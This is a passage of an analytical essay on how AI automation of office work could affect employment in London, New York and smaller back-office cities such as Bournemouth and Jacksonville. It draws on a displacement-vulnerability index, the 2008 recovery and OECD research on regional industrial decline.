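The difference between large and small places is probably larger than this map shows. Each occupation gets one score for the whole country, so a payroll clerk in Manhattan gets the same score as one in Laramie. The Manhattan clerk can apply to thousands of nearby employers, while the one in Laramie may have only a few. The scores also leave out differences between individuals, so a 30-year-old analyst with savings gets the same score as a 58-year-old analyst with a large mortgage.

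Professionals who lose their jobs may also take larger pay cuts, even if they find new work quickly. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 study by Braga in which wages fell by 20% for displaced workers with a degree, compared with 3% for those who hadn't finished high school. Other research they cite finds smaller losses among educated workers.

### If many office jobs shrink together

The index is based mostly on studies of local events such as plant closures, after which displaced workers could look for similar jobs elsewhere. Manning and colleagues say it is most informative when displacement is fairly isolated. If AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' characteristics.

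The formula for transferable skills shows why. It measures the average similarity between a worker's occupation and all the others, weighted by their employment and expected growth. Suppose half of all jobs are in offices and have a similarity of 0.9 to an analyst's job, while the rest have a similarity of 0.5. The analyst's transferability is then 0.7. If 40% of the office jobs disappear, the average becomes

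(0.6 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 1.6 = 0.65

When many office workers lose their jobs at once, the analyst's chances of finding another could fall sharply while the score barely changes. The formula includes growth forecasts for the occupations that workers might move to, but it doesn't count how many other people want the same job. Suppose that in an ordinary year 1,000 office workers lose their jobs and employers advertise 5,000 suitable vacancies, or five for each person. If 10,000 people lose their jobs and only 2,000 vacancies remain, five people compete for each one.

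Living in a dense city would also help less, because nearby employers are useful only if they are hiring. Savings would still cover living costs, at least if share prices held up. Of the four measures, savings also correlate most strongly with exposure, at 0.59, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills. The finding that exposed workers are better protected would therefore partly hold in a general decline in office work, but more because they could afford a long search than because they would find a similar job.

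Displaced professionals might also take jobs that would otherwise have gone to less qualified people. A former analyst could become an office manager, and the person who would have had that job might end up as a receptionist or out of work. Job losses that began among well-paid staff could then reach the clerks with the least savings.

### What happened after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is the closest recent case of a shock centred on finance in London and New York. Employment in New York's securities industry eventually passed its pre-crisis peak, reaching 201,500 in 2024, the most since 2000, according to Newsday.

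By the same figure, New York's finance industry employed no more people in 2024 than at the start of the century. Its profits and pay made the city richer, but even with a full recovery in finance, any growth in the city's total employment had to come from other industries.

Not everyone in London recovered from the crisis. *Can London get the best of AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that speakers at a conference in November 2026 said take-home pay for lower-paid Londoners was still below its 2008 level after inflation. One in 15 Londoners is unemployed, the highest rate in the country, and unemployment among those aged 16 to 24 is just under 25%. These problems have many causes besides the crisis, including weak wage growth across Britain, but they show that a city can have a successful financial district while many of its residents struggle.

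The recovery from the 2008 crisis is probably too optimistic a guide to how financial centres would recover from job losses caused by AI. Banks cut staff then because they had lost money and had much less business. Governments rescued the financial system, clients came back, and banks needed people to do much the same work as before. If AI does the reconciliations, more trading won't bring back as many reconciliation clerks. The crisis shows that these cities can survive a few bad years in finance, but not that they could replace a large part of their office work if it disappeared permanently.

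Recovery also depends on the industry staying where it is. SIFMA's *2026 The Street the City and the State* (2026), from the American securities industry's trade body, describes the industry as still heavily concentrated in New York City "for now", despite its dispersal after the pandemic. Florida and Texas are among the states competing for these jobs, so New York could lose jobs to relocation as well as automation.

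### City, factory town or back office

Besides their size, evidence from past industrial decline gives reason to expect less concentrated losses in financial centres. Ahrend, Baertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring industrial restructuring pressure in regions*, developed an index of job losses in declining industries and applied it to urban areas in six countries, including the UK and the US. Barreto and colleagues summarise OECD work on how areas under this pressure adapted between 1975 and 2023. More than half withstood it or recovered within a decade. Places with more universities, a broader service sector and a younger population coped better, and London and New York have all three. The OECD (2026) adds that capital regions usually offer better job prospects than the rest of a country.

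People who expect losses as severe as those in manufacturing towns can reply that AI could make many service industries decline together. A broad service sector has helped cities because that doesn't usually happen. AI could also eliminate jobs faster than the China shock, which took 19 years to eliminate the equivalent of 1.9% of jobs in a typical exposed American zone. Much of that adjustment happened as people retired. In the Shockwave scenario, New York falls about 6% below its baseline in roughly three years. Few people would have retired by then, and new industries would have had little time to grow.

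Smaller back-office cities may be more exposed than either financial centres or manufacturing towns. Banks have put large operations centres in places such as Bournemouth, Belfast and Jacksonville, Florida, where staff and offices cost less than in London or New York. The clerks and processing staff there work in the occupations most at risk, and they are usually less able than analysts to adapt to losing a job. Their city may also have few other employers of the same kind.

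Suppose a city has 80,000 jobs, 12% of them in processing for banks and insurers, and AI eliminates half of those. The city loses 4,800 jobs, or 6%. With a multiplier of 0.5, the total loss rises to 9%. That is less than the invented factory town loses, but several times the loss in a large city where AI affects only finance. Because the processing jobs are less well paid, fewer local businesses probably depend on each one, so the multiplier could be lower than 0.5.

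The argument makes sense, but the American map of vulnerable workers gives it only indirect support. The most vulnerable places on that map have many clerks because of universities and state governments, not banks. A public university may also be slower to cut staff than a bank with shareholders, so two places with the same share of clerks could lose jobs at very different rates.

Standard Chartered's planned cuts to its overseas back offices fit the argument better. But those offices are in or near large cities, and a smaller city with only the processing work would have less to replace it with.

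Low costs could still protect some back offices. A bank that needs 4,000 clerks instead of 10,000 may close its most expensive site and keep the cheapest. Bournemouth could then gain work from London even as the bank employed fewer clerks overall.
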